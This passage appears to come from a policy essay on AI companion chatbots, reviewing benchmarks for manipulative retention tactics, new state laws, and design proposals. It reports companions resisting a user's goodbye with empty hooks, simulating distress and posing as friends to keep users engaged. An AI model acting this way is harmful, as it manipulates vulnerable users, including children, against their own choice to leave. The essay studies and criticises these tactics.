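*CompanionBench* would also miss the hook. Every conversation lasts exactly 20 turns, so a companion cannot prolong one by resisting a goodbye.

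Other tests measure undesirable behaviour directly but use very short exchanges. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA* from 368 prompts, such as one in which a user says she loves the chatbot, and recorded whether each reply encouraged companionship or maintained boundaries. Encouragement was much more common in every model they tested. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six dark patterns, including attempts to retain the user by posing as a friend.

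A test that stops after one reply cannot identify an empty hook. "Before you go, one more thing" might introduce a reminder to take medicine, and the grader would have to answer "What is it?" to find out. A one-reply test also cannot detect whether a companion becomes clingier after six months. A better test would continue until the simulated user managed to leave, and count how many times she had to say goodbye. Testers could repeat it with companions that had a long shared history with her.

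From July 2027, SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks a new companion poses to children, and a company that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why. The law also requires independent audits from 2029, but exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032. OpenAI will need an audit, but many dedicated companion apps are small enough to be exempt until then.

### Design proposals and objections to them

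The proposal with the best evidence is that companions should simply say goodbye when a user wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that most people who received a neutral farewell left at once, and Flourish's record shows that an app can do this consistently. Chen and Hiniker would also have companions accept a break-up gracefully. Nobody has tested that, but a user who wants to leave for good has at least as strong a claim to a simple goodbye as one who wants to end a conversation.

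Removing simulated distress also has some support, and companies would probably lose little, because the plea put readers off the app. The benefit to users is less certain, because the experiments did not test people who had used a companion for months.

Students who texted each other became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot did not, which is indirect evidence for prompting users to talk to other people. Shi and colleagues suggest periodic reminders to share a concern with a friend, relative or professional. These reminders could be painful for users who have nobody to tell, and other users could tire of them, as they might of stock advice like "take a breath".

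Practical help may work better than reminders. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026), 17 young adults imagined how AI should help with difficult emotions. Some wanted to rehearse a hard conversation, and one described asking AI how to word things and how to withdraw if it went badly. Participants also saw a risk that AI would leave users to do all the work of a relationship. The study collected ideas and did not test whether they help.

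The case for limiting memory is weaker, and the evidence so far gives little reason to take it away from adults. Memory had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, and users objected when Chai hid older messages. Shi and colleagues still recommend limits, and both new state laws impose them for minors.

Shi and colleagues also want companies to stop tuning emotional support to measures of engagement. No experiment has compared companies that reward engagement with companies that don't. The proposal is still sensible because it addresses why companies keep hooks, whereas they could get around a ban on particular phrases by using new ones. To enforce the proposal, regulators would need access to companies' internal targets.

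Adults may object that nobody else should decide what kind of companion they can have. Someone who enjoys a jealous boyfriend in a story harms no one, and a rule against all simulated emotion would spoil the story for her. This is a good argument against applying New York's list to adults, but not against companions simply accepting a goodbye, since letting her leave respects her choice. A company could still offer clinginess as a setting she can choose to turn on, provided that it stops when she really says goodbye.

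People who already rely on a companion raise a different objection, that protective rules can hurt them. Half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues studied followed safety concerns or legal pressure. New York's law takes effect only nine weeks after the governor signed it, so a teenager who has confided in the same character for a year may find in January that it no longer remembers her troubles or says it cares. Legislators could require practical help for users whenever a new rule changes their companion. This kind of help was associated with a smaller rise in loneliness after earlier disruptions.
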